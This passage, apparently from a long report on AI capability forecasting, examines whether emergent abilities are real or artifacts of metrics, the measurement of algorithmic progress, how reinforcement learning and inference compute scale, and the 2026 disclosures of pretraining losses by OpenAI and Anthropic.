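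These experiments show that scoring can produce a jump, but not that it produced most of the published ones. To investigate that, Schaeffer and colleagues looked at BIG-Bench and found that over 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two of its 39 metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This suggests that scoring did produce most of those jumps, though the evidence would be weaker if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics anyway. BIG-Bench also has nearly 90,000 combinations of task, metric and model family, so a search through them will find some jumps by chance.

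Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores were flat. But they considered the explanation incomplete, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and errors can't compound. Schaeffer and colleagues don't rule out emergent abilities in language models.

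### Tasks that allow no partial credit

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, accepts the p^k mechanism but doesn't think it makes the abilities a mirage. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), he gives the analogy of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height rises steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks are like the hurdle, because a long chain of reasoning can fail if any step is wrong. Barak adds that people often don't know how to break a task into separately scorable steps until they have solved it. Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, they may not know which new tasks a model with ten times the compute will be able to do.

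A sudden jump in the useful score matters to someone who wants a working program, whatever causes it. A forecaster needs to find a measure that changes before that score does.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures very low success rates without breaking up the task. Its method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a question up to 100,000 times, until an answer passes. If the first pass comes on attempt K, the estimated success rate is 1/K. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rose steadily with model size. The trend predicted a 2.4-billion-parameter model's score on programming problems to within 0.05%, but the extrapolation was short because one of the smaller models already had 1.5 billion parameters.

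On some tasks the success rate rose faster than the usual formula allows, even at this resolution, so coarse measurement doesn't fully explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. PassUntil doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because random guesses succeed so often that they hide rare real successes.

### Thresholds in the loss

Multiple-choice tests provide some of the best evidence that scoring doesn't fully explain why abilities seem to appear suddenly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text. It plotted their scores on 12 tests against loss instead of model size. Models with equal loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

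On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed gradually. Two of these four were exam-style tests, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and two were sets of school mathematics problems. Du and colleagues think the four tests are harder than the rest. The multiple-choice format doesn't explain the difference, because a reading test with a similar format improved from the start.

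They then rescored the two exam-style tests with continuous measures. The probability of the correct option also began to improve only at the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved earlier, but this was misleading. If the correct answers to a four-option test are spread evenly over A, B, C and D, a model that always gives A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 0.25 has a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.75. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, so only scores below 0.75 show progress.

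Du and colleagues raise the same objection to a result from Schaeffer and colleagues, who made jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappear by switching to the Brier score. If those scores were averaged over the answer options, as Du and colleagues suspect, only the largest model did better than uniform guessing. The smaller models' smooth improvement would then come from becoming less confidently wrong, not from gaining the ability being tested.

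The curve bends at these thresholds rather than jumping. Once the loss has fallen below 2.2, a forecaster can extrapolate the rise, but can't locate the threshold from the scores of models with a higher loss. An ability can therefore be hard to predict even though it grows gradually once it has appeared.

The results also undermine the idea that these abilities belong to large models as such. A smaller model can cross the threshold if it trains for long enough, and Du and colleagues point out that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model outscored the largest GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in an artificial recall task, where models of different sizes mostly made the transition at about the same loss. The value of 2.2, however, holds only for Du and colleagues' own tokenizer and training text. (OpenAI has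 since linked abilities to particular losses in its own models, which a later section covers.)

### Abrupt changes during training

Some changes are sudden on any measure. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens a model draws on at each position. An induction head finds an earlier place where the current token appeared and makes the token that followed it there more likely to come next. If a story has already mentioned the Dursleys, an induction head helps the model complete the name when its first token appears again.

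Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked how induction heads formed in 34 transformers. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed in the same window. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the rise, since the measure is a difference between two losses. The change was also large enough to show as a bump in the average loss curve.

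One-layer models never made this change, because an induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information from each token to the next. When the team altered the design so that an induction head needed only one layer, one-layer models made the change too. Disabling the induction heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is only correlational and comes from about 15 checkpoints per run.

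But a sudden change during training needn't produce a jump with scale. Olsson and colleagues found that the change occurred in the same window in models of very different sizes, and in large models the window came only 1% to 2% of the way through training. A chart of finished models would show a difference between one-layer and two-layer models, but none among larger ones. A jump with scale would appear only if smaller models finished training before the change occurred.

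Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a public family of models with many saved checkpoints. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, every run succeeded at the two largest sizes, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, though the timing varied widely among successful runs. In each successful run, the probability of the right token rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

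The team then copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the leap into the checkpoint before it. This gave the earlier checkpoint most of the improvement, so learning where to attend was apparently the bottleneck. However, each task was a single prompt, and an average over many questions would probably rise more gradually.

Knowing the mechanism behind an ability can give some warning before it appears. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed. They learned to copy repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The attention head that looks at the previous token formed a median of 975 steps earlier, while the best alarm based on the training loss came only 50 steps ahead. But in an artificial language where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, the alarm based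 on this head also went off in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning to copy. Requiring early signs of copying in the model's output as well removed these false alarms. The method depends on knowing which internal changes come before an ability, and nobody knows this for most abilities of practical interest.

Even the order in which abilities appear depends partly on how "learned" is defined. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared the order across pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.86 when a skill counted as learned once the model reached a fixed score, but 0.53 when the threshold was half of the model's own best score.

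### Repeated runs that fall into two groups

Most scaling charts show only one training run per size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than any in the training data. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped when the successful group became the larger one.

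Suppose successful training runs score 95%, failed runs score 5%, and the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises in even steps from 14% to 86%. But a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 5% to 95%, at a size that depends on luck. There is a 41% chance that the score will drop at least once as size increases.

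The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so the metric didn't create them. The results also don't fit a fixed size threshold, because some runs began to succeed at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most runs did. A chart with one run per size would probably overestimate the minimum size for the ability.

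To try larger models affordably, the team replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with random values, 80 times. They trained each copy further on news text with 10% MMLU questions mixed in. The 0.5-billion-parameter copies split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter copies all scored around 25% or higher. The split also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, but the general training loss varied smoothly from run to run.

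This is good evidence that runs can split on a familiar benchmark, but weaker evidence about frontier models. The copies shared most of their starting parameters, and they differed mainly in how well they handled the answer format, not in knowledge. Companies also have little reason to train the same frontier model twice, so how often such runs would split is unknown.

### Fine-tuning small models to find the threshold

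*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) forecasts jumps in ability from models that all still perform at chance, by fine-tuning them, which here means training them further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher loss than models that see only a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning examples, the ability appears at an even higher loss.

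The team fine-tuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data. For each amount, they fitted a line that is flat until the loss reaches a threshold E and then rises. The thresholds followed the formula

E = k × (log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which models should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

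Snell and colleagues checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They also left out the later small checkpoints to measure how far ahead the method worked.

| Test | Compute at which the ability appeared, relative to the largest run in the fit |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

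A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true threshold, which is a generous margin. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model with 3 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens would need roughly six to eight times the compute to lower its loss by that much. A forecast could therefore count as successful even if its error was larger than how far ahead it was predicting, although many of the actual errors were much smaller.

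The team also tried a harder case, a set of programming problems called APPS. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved only 0.16% of them. The team predicted that a Llama 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released one that large, so the prediction remains untested. The forecast of GPT-4's coding score extrapolated much further, by a factor of a thousand, but it started from models that already solved some of the problems.

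### Five tests for an apparent jump

The first test is to change the metric, because this needs no new training. Researchers can give partial credit or use the probability of the correct answer, as long as they compare the result with what guessing would produce. If small models beat that baseline and improve smoothly, the underlying skill grew gradually and a forecaster can extrapolate it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that such measures make MMLU and four other benchmarks more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the target compute. Users may still see a sudden change even if the curve is smooth. If the new measure also stays at the guessing level and then rises, all-or-nothing scoring doesn't fully explain the pattern.

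The next step is to test model sizes between the last failure and the first success. Of the GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, the largest was 26 times the size of the second largest, a gap wide enough to make almost any steep curve look like a step. Checkpoints from a single run can substitute for new models and take less compute, since models with equal loss tend to score alike. If the new points fill in the rise, the ability improves steeply but continuously, and researchers can fit a curve to it. If the gap stays, or the scores go up and down, the cause may be luck.

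Repeating the runs with new seeds tests whether an apparent jump is due to chance differences between runs. If runs of the same size split into those that succeed and those that fail, the quantity to forecast is the chance of success, and a single run can't locate a threshold. If all runs fail below some size and all succeed above it, that is good evidence of a real threshold for that training recipe. A few seeds may not be enough, because if each run has a 30% chance of success, five runs will all fail about 17% of the time, and ten will all fail about 3% of the time.

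A larger test set, or more attempts per question, can show whether a model that scored zero sometimes succeeds. If small models have tiny success rates that rise with size, the apparent jump arose at least partly because the original test was too small to detect them. If the models still never succeed, researchers have only an upper limit on their success rate. A model that fails 3,000 independent questions probably has a success rate below 0.1%, but if each answer requires 30 correct tokens, it could still be getting almost 80% of tokens right.

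Fine-tuning is useful for forecasting abilities that no available model shows. If fine-tuned small models begin to succeed, and the threshold for success moves steadily as the amount of fine-tuning data changes, it is reasonable to forecast results at two to four times the compute. If they still fail, the ability may be far off or the fine-tuning data may be poor. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may also work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those of AI agents, so failure on them is especially weak evidence that the next model will fail.

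## Separating scale from better methods and later training

Researchers fit a scaling law to models trained in the same way at different sizes. Companies rarely train commercial models released a year apart in the same way. Between releases, a company changes the architecture, optimizer, data and post-training, and it may also let the model write more before it answers. Any of these changes can improve the model, so higher scores alone are not evidence that the company used more compute or that extra compute caused the improvement.

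Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is at most 2.6 times as much. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, that increase would lower the loss by only 0.01 to 0.02 nats, which can't account for two years of progress.

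The disclosed total includes post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, but it covers only the run that produced each model. It excludes the large amount of compute Anthropic uses for experiments and for generating training data. A reply in the same thread points out that, because the disclosure uses the word "most", the largest Claude models could have used more than 10²⁶.

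### Effective compute

Forecasters often combine scale and better methods in one number called effective compute, which is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same performance with the methods of an earlier reference date. If a run uses 10²⁵ FLOP and methods have become four times as efficient since the reference date, its effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

To measure an efficiency gain, researchers train models of several sizes with both the old and new methods and plot loss against compute for each. They pick a loss that both methods reach and divide the old method's compute by the new one's. If the old method needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach that loss and the new one needs 2.5 × 10²⁰, the gain is fourfold.

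A small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. If a new method lowers the loss of a Chinchilla-sized run by 0.02 nats, the old method would need roughly twice the compute to match it.

Researchers can also hold compute fixed and measure how much ability improves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates progress both ways, measuring ability with a score calculated from benchmark results rather than with the loss. Since the benchmarks test finished models, its estimates include post-training improvements that a comparison of pretraining losses would miss.

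Effective compute makes it easy to multiply the growth rate of training compute by the rate of gains from better methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If better methods contribute another factor of three a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, which is also the rough guess in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* The multiplication is valid only if the gain from better methods doesn't depend on how much compute a developer has.

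### Algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023

The best-known estimate of that gain comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered published results for over 400 models on standard collections of text and used the 231 that had enough information.

They added time to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula by replacing the parameters, N, and the training tokens, D, with effective versions:

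N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)),

where Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference date, and a and b are fitted rates of progress. A model published later therefore counts as if it were larger and had seen more text. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, the two rates add up. If effective parameters and effective tokens each doubled every 17 months, effective compute would double every eight and a half.

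Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This uncertainty compounds over time. Over ten years, halving every 8.4 months would make methods about 20,000 times as efficient, while halving every 14 months would give a factor of 380 and every 5 months a factor of 17 million. Even so, growth in compute contributed more to the improvement over the period they studied than better methods did.

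Their formula treats better methods as a multiplier that depends on the date but not the size of the run. They compared around 90 variants by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The variants that let the scaling exponents differ or change over time did nearly as well as the chosen one (R² of 0.88 to 0.91, against 0.91). So the data provide little evidence on whether new methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale or save more in larger runs.

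### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual improvements behind the estimate, which they put at a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. For most components, the increase was less than a factor of two.

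The improvements also overlapped. Their separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the modern transformer was measured to be only 7.9 times as efficient as the best type of model from before 2017. Including published estimates for improvements not tested in the experiments (mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers) brought the total to about 76, which still left a factor of 290 unexplained.

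Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by changing the scale of the comparison. They trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, with up to 20.5 million. They then subtracted an estimated irreducible loss of 1.9 nats from the measured losses. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats.

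The gap widens because the two scaling laws have different exponents. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−p) with the old method and as C^(−q) with the new one, where C is compute and q is larger than p. To match an old run that used compute C, the new method needs compute proportional to C^(p/q). The factor by which it reduces compute therefore grows as C^(1 − p/q), so no single multiplier describes the gain.

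Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023, the gains were as follows.

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by Kaplan's 2020 law | 352 times |
| Kaplan's split of compute to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. Chinchilla's rule also helps more at larger scales, because Kaplan's law gives nearly the right model size for small runs but increasingly oversized models as runs grow. Ho and colleagues had independently estimated its benefit at a factor of two to four for the largest models.

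A rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the baseline used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but using the same algorithm. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because each model is larger and the gap widens with size. Their advantage over dense transformers stays at a factor of two, so its growth rate is zero.

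The models in Ho and colleagues' data also grew over time, so their formula probably counted some gains from scale as gains from the passage of time. Multiplying separate growth rates for compute and methods then overstates how independent the two are. If compute stopped growing, some of the measured algorithmic progress would stop too.

Small laboratories have also benefited less than the headline figure suggests. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have improved efficiency only 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give for hardware. A researcher with a small budget may also discard a method that would have helped greatly in a large run.

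The figure of 352 deserves little confidence because it is extrapolated from tiny models across many powers of ten, and errors in small runs can change the slope of a fitted line, as they did in Kaplan's law. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow their gap with transformers. The transformer exponent of 0.093 does fall within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found with the same tokenizer. The two scale-dependent changes also still accounted for most of the total gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in exponents by 25% in either direction. The evidence that gains can depend on scale is much stronger than the evidence for how large they were in 2023.

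All these accounts are weakest on data, because the measured gain from a better dataset depends on the text used for testing. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 paper comparing web datasets, in which most older ones were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. The paper claims a factor of ten for its own carefully filtered dataset.

### How reinforcement learning scales

In the form of reinforcement learning now used for reasoning, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This stage took 100,000 GPU-hours for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models.

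Both figures come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who wanted to make this stage as predictable as pretraining. They held out 1,000 mathematics problems, had the model attempt each one 16 times at regular intervals during training, and fitted the pass rate with the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the pass rate before training, and A is the pass rate the curve approaches as compute, C, grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate climbs. Going from a tenth of the total gain to nine tenths takes 9 times as much compute when B is 2 and 81 times as much when B is 1.

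The power laws used for pretraining have no such midpoint. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the reducible loss. The reinforcement learning curve instead starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Well past the midpoint, the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks as a power law, C^(−B). Khatri and colleagues chose the S-shaped curve because a pass rate can't exceed 100% and power-law fits proved less stable.

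A pretraining law compares finished runs of different sizes, while this curve follows a single model through one run on a fixed set of problems. The curve can help a team decide whether to continue a run or which of several recipes to use, but it doesn't predict how well the same recipe would work on a larger base model.

For their largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest of the run. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours remained accurate up to 45,000. These forecasts extended to only two to three times the compute used for fitting, whereas pretraining forecasts have extended to 300 times or more.

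Results from a short range of compute can't show whether the ceiling is real. The table compares an invented curve of this shape with a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The curve rises from 30% towards a ceiling of 60%, with B set to 1. The line has the same height and slope as the curve at the midpoint.

| Compute relative to the midpoint | Curve with a ceiling | Straight line in log compute |
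|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40.0% | 39.8% |
| 1 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| 10 | 57.3% | 62.3% |
| 100 | 59.7% | 79.5% |

A team that stopped at twice the midpoint could not tell the two formulas apart, even though they imply very different returns from a much larger run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the same problem in real runs. Both formulas fitted the training data with an average R² above 0.99, because performance usually levels off later than most researchers can afford to train. Extrapolations were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less so for coding and planning.

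Even a well-measured ceiling for reinforcement learning applies only to the training recipe used. Many systems generate attempts on one set of chips and update the model on another, and small rounding differences between the two distort the updates. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Across three repeats of their final recipe, the uncertainty in the ceiling was about 0.02, far smaller than this increase.

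Longer answers, larger batches and larger models also raised the performance ceiling. Runs with long answers and large batches improved more slowly at first but later overtook the others, so a team that chose its recipe from short trials would have picked the wrong one. The mixture-of-experts model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A better base model gains more from reinforcement learning, so a forecaster cannot simply add the separate contributions of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

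Khatri and colleagues mostly measured progress on problems from the same collection as the training problems. With small batches, the pass rate on those problems kept improving after results on other benchmarks had stopped improving, so a smooth curve on problems like the training ones is weaker evidence of wider ability than it appears.

### Inference compute and the logarithmic axis

Developers can also improve answers by using more inference compute, the compute used to run a model after training. They can let a reasoning model work for longer, or run a model many times and choose among the results. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, but reasoning models use more compute per answer.

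When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it published charts of accuracy rising steadily against the logarithm of compute. In a Forethought essay on such charts, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that an old method can produce the same steady line if given enough compute, because the logarithmic axis obscures how fast compute is growing. He compares o1's charts with an experiment that ran ordinary models up to thousands of times per problem and scored only the best answer. Accuracy in that experiment also rose in a nearly straight line between about 20% and 80%.

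The results of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people, show how this can mislead. In a chart of the results, the more expensive version of o3 scored 88%, compared with 32% for the best o1 result. But it used over 1,000 times as much inference compute as the cheapest o1 setting and cost about $3,000 per puzzle. OpenAI had also trained the o3 versions on puzzles of this type. The chart did not show o1 and o3 at the same compute, so readers could not tell how much of the difference came from a better model.

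A fair comparison needs results for both models over an overlapping range of compute. If the new model's curve has the same shape but lies further left, it reaches each score with a fixed fraction of the compute the old model needs. Ord considers a steeper curve or a higher plateau more impressive, because the advantage then grows with compute. Khatri and colleagues' constants describe the same differences for training. A lower C_mid moves the curve left, a higher B makes it steeper, and a higher A raises the plateau.

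### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

The figures Anthropic published in December 2026 give the clearest evidence of how much pretraining loss leaves out. The scores in the table come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
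| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models had nearly identical losses, yet the last scored more than ten points higher than the first. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so ranking the two by pretraining loss would put the weaker model first.

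Losses from Anthropic and OpenAI are not comparable because the companies measured them on different text, and OpenAI used its own code. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, the capability scores also come from different test configurations. Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public ones. This difference weakens comparisons between Claude and GPT models, but not the main result, which holds within each company.

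*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's improvement over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Inference compute must also have contributed, since o3 is a reasoning model and GPT-4o is not. The scores don't show how much each contributed, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to use long reasoning well. A developer could separate the two effects by testing both models at several limits on answer length.

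Loss still matters when later training is similar. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss, scored ten points higher. But small differences in loss don't reliably predict scores, even within one company. An unreleased Claude model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 versus 0.243) but also a lower score (175.8 versus 177.4). The relationship between loss and capability can also change over time. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, but capability scores have not sped up to match.

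Loss can also get worse without harming the finished model. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several ways this could happen, including a different learning-rate decay at the end of pretraining, an added training objective, or test text in a format the model rarely saw. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but it could be brilliant in every other way.

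Kaplan nevertheless considers loss a better guide to ability than training compute, because methods have improved so quickly. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Loss reflects better pretraining methods and leaves out only the effects of anything done after pretraining, whereas compute doesn't reflect better methods at any stage.

### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

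Ivanov compared 19 open-weight reasoning models to estimate how quickly later training was improving. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to a trillion parameters. A linear formula based on release date and tokenizer-adjusted base-model loss explained 90% of the variation in their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The gain of 6.9 points a year at equal loss has a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. This is 52% (interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight models gained overall. Ivanov infers that if the same holds elsewhere, a cap on base-model loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

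Ivanov got similar estimates from separate mixtures of web text, code and other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The mixtures were a response to the objection that OpenAI had used code for its test, and newer models train on more code, which would make their losses look better than their general ability. Restricting the sample to one developer's models changed the estimate more, though it stayed within the margin of error.

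The 6.9 points attributed to release date reflect more than reinforcement learning. They include the effects of everything other than loss that changed over those 18 months, such as better post-training, longer reasoning and closer attention to the kinds of questions used in benchmarks. Because there are only 19 models and loss tends to fall over time, some of the effect of loss can also be wrongly attributed to release date, or the reverse.

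Every model in the sample was a reasoning model, so the estimate leaves out the initial gain from adding reasoning to a conventional model. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Sonnet's score rose 10.5 points at constant loss in the eight months to February 2025. Ivanov's rate is for steady improvement within one approach to post-training, and it would probably be too low for a period when developers adopted another change as large as the move to reasoning.

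## Reading the trend across successive frontier models

Until late 2026, outsiders had little except public benchmark scores for comparing successive frontier models. On November 22, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models, and Anthropic followed twelve days later. Both companies' losses fell faster in 2026 than before, and the change was much larger at OpenAI. The cause is hard to establish from what they published.

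### OpenAI's losses

Pachocki proposes loss as a common measure of progress. According to 机器之心's account of the argument, loss captures a broad range of abilities in a single number, doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as benchmark scores do, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same held-out code from its own codebase.

The table combines figures from 机器之心 and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct next tokens.

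| Model | Date | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | early 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76 to the first groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability would be about 50%. The link at 0.76 is much weaker evidence than the thresholds that Du and colleagues found across models of many sizes. OpenAI has only one or two models near 0.76, and it also trained them with reinforcement learning, so the mathematics can't be credited to the loss alone. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark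 that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's expectation is a reasonable guess that something important will happen between 0.68 and 0.70, but not a prediction of what it will be.

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses in the measure, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) summarize in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Losses are hard to compare across companies, they aren't tied to evaluations that anyone could act on, they miss advances made outside pretraining, and nobody knows the floor, or irreducible loss, of this text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily fix the first problem with a shared dataset. The unknown floor causes the most trouble for anyone reading the trend, because the amount of progress that a given fall in loss represents depends on it.

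### METR's two lines

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint in February 2026, to OpenAI's losses, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss falls by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.12 between February and November 2026, compared with about 0.07 over the three years before.

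The break is easy to see, but the ratio of seven is uncertain. METR puts it between about four and ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). The earlier rate is close to zero, so a small error in it changes the ratio a lot. If the later rate stays at 0.156, an earlier rate of 0.039 gives a ratio of four, and 0.016 gives ten.

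A straight line also fits the years before 2026 poorly. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly moved for almost three years, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5. The rate of 0.022 a year averages the steep drop and the flat period that followed. Starting the chart at GPT-4 would make the break in 2026 look larger, even though the 2026 models would be the same.

The chart also has more points than underlying pretraining runs. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, probably because OpenAI built both on the same base model. Points that share a base model make the flat stretch look better established than it is.

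The dates can also distort the trend. Raschka describes the horizontal axis as the date of release or evaluation, and a company can finish pretraining months before it releases the product. Suppose a company finishes two base models a year apart, then releases the first after six months and the second after two. The models are eight months apart on the chart, so the loss seems to fall 50% faster than it did. A company that shortens its release process will therefore seem to make faster progress in pretraining for a while. Unreleased models make this worse because they have no release delay, so leaving OpenAI's out of the fit was sensible.

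### A chart without compute

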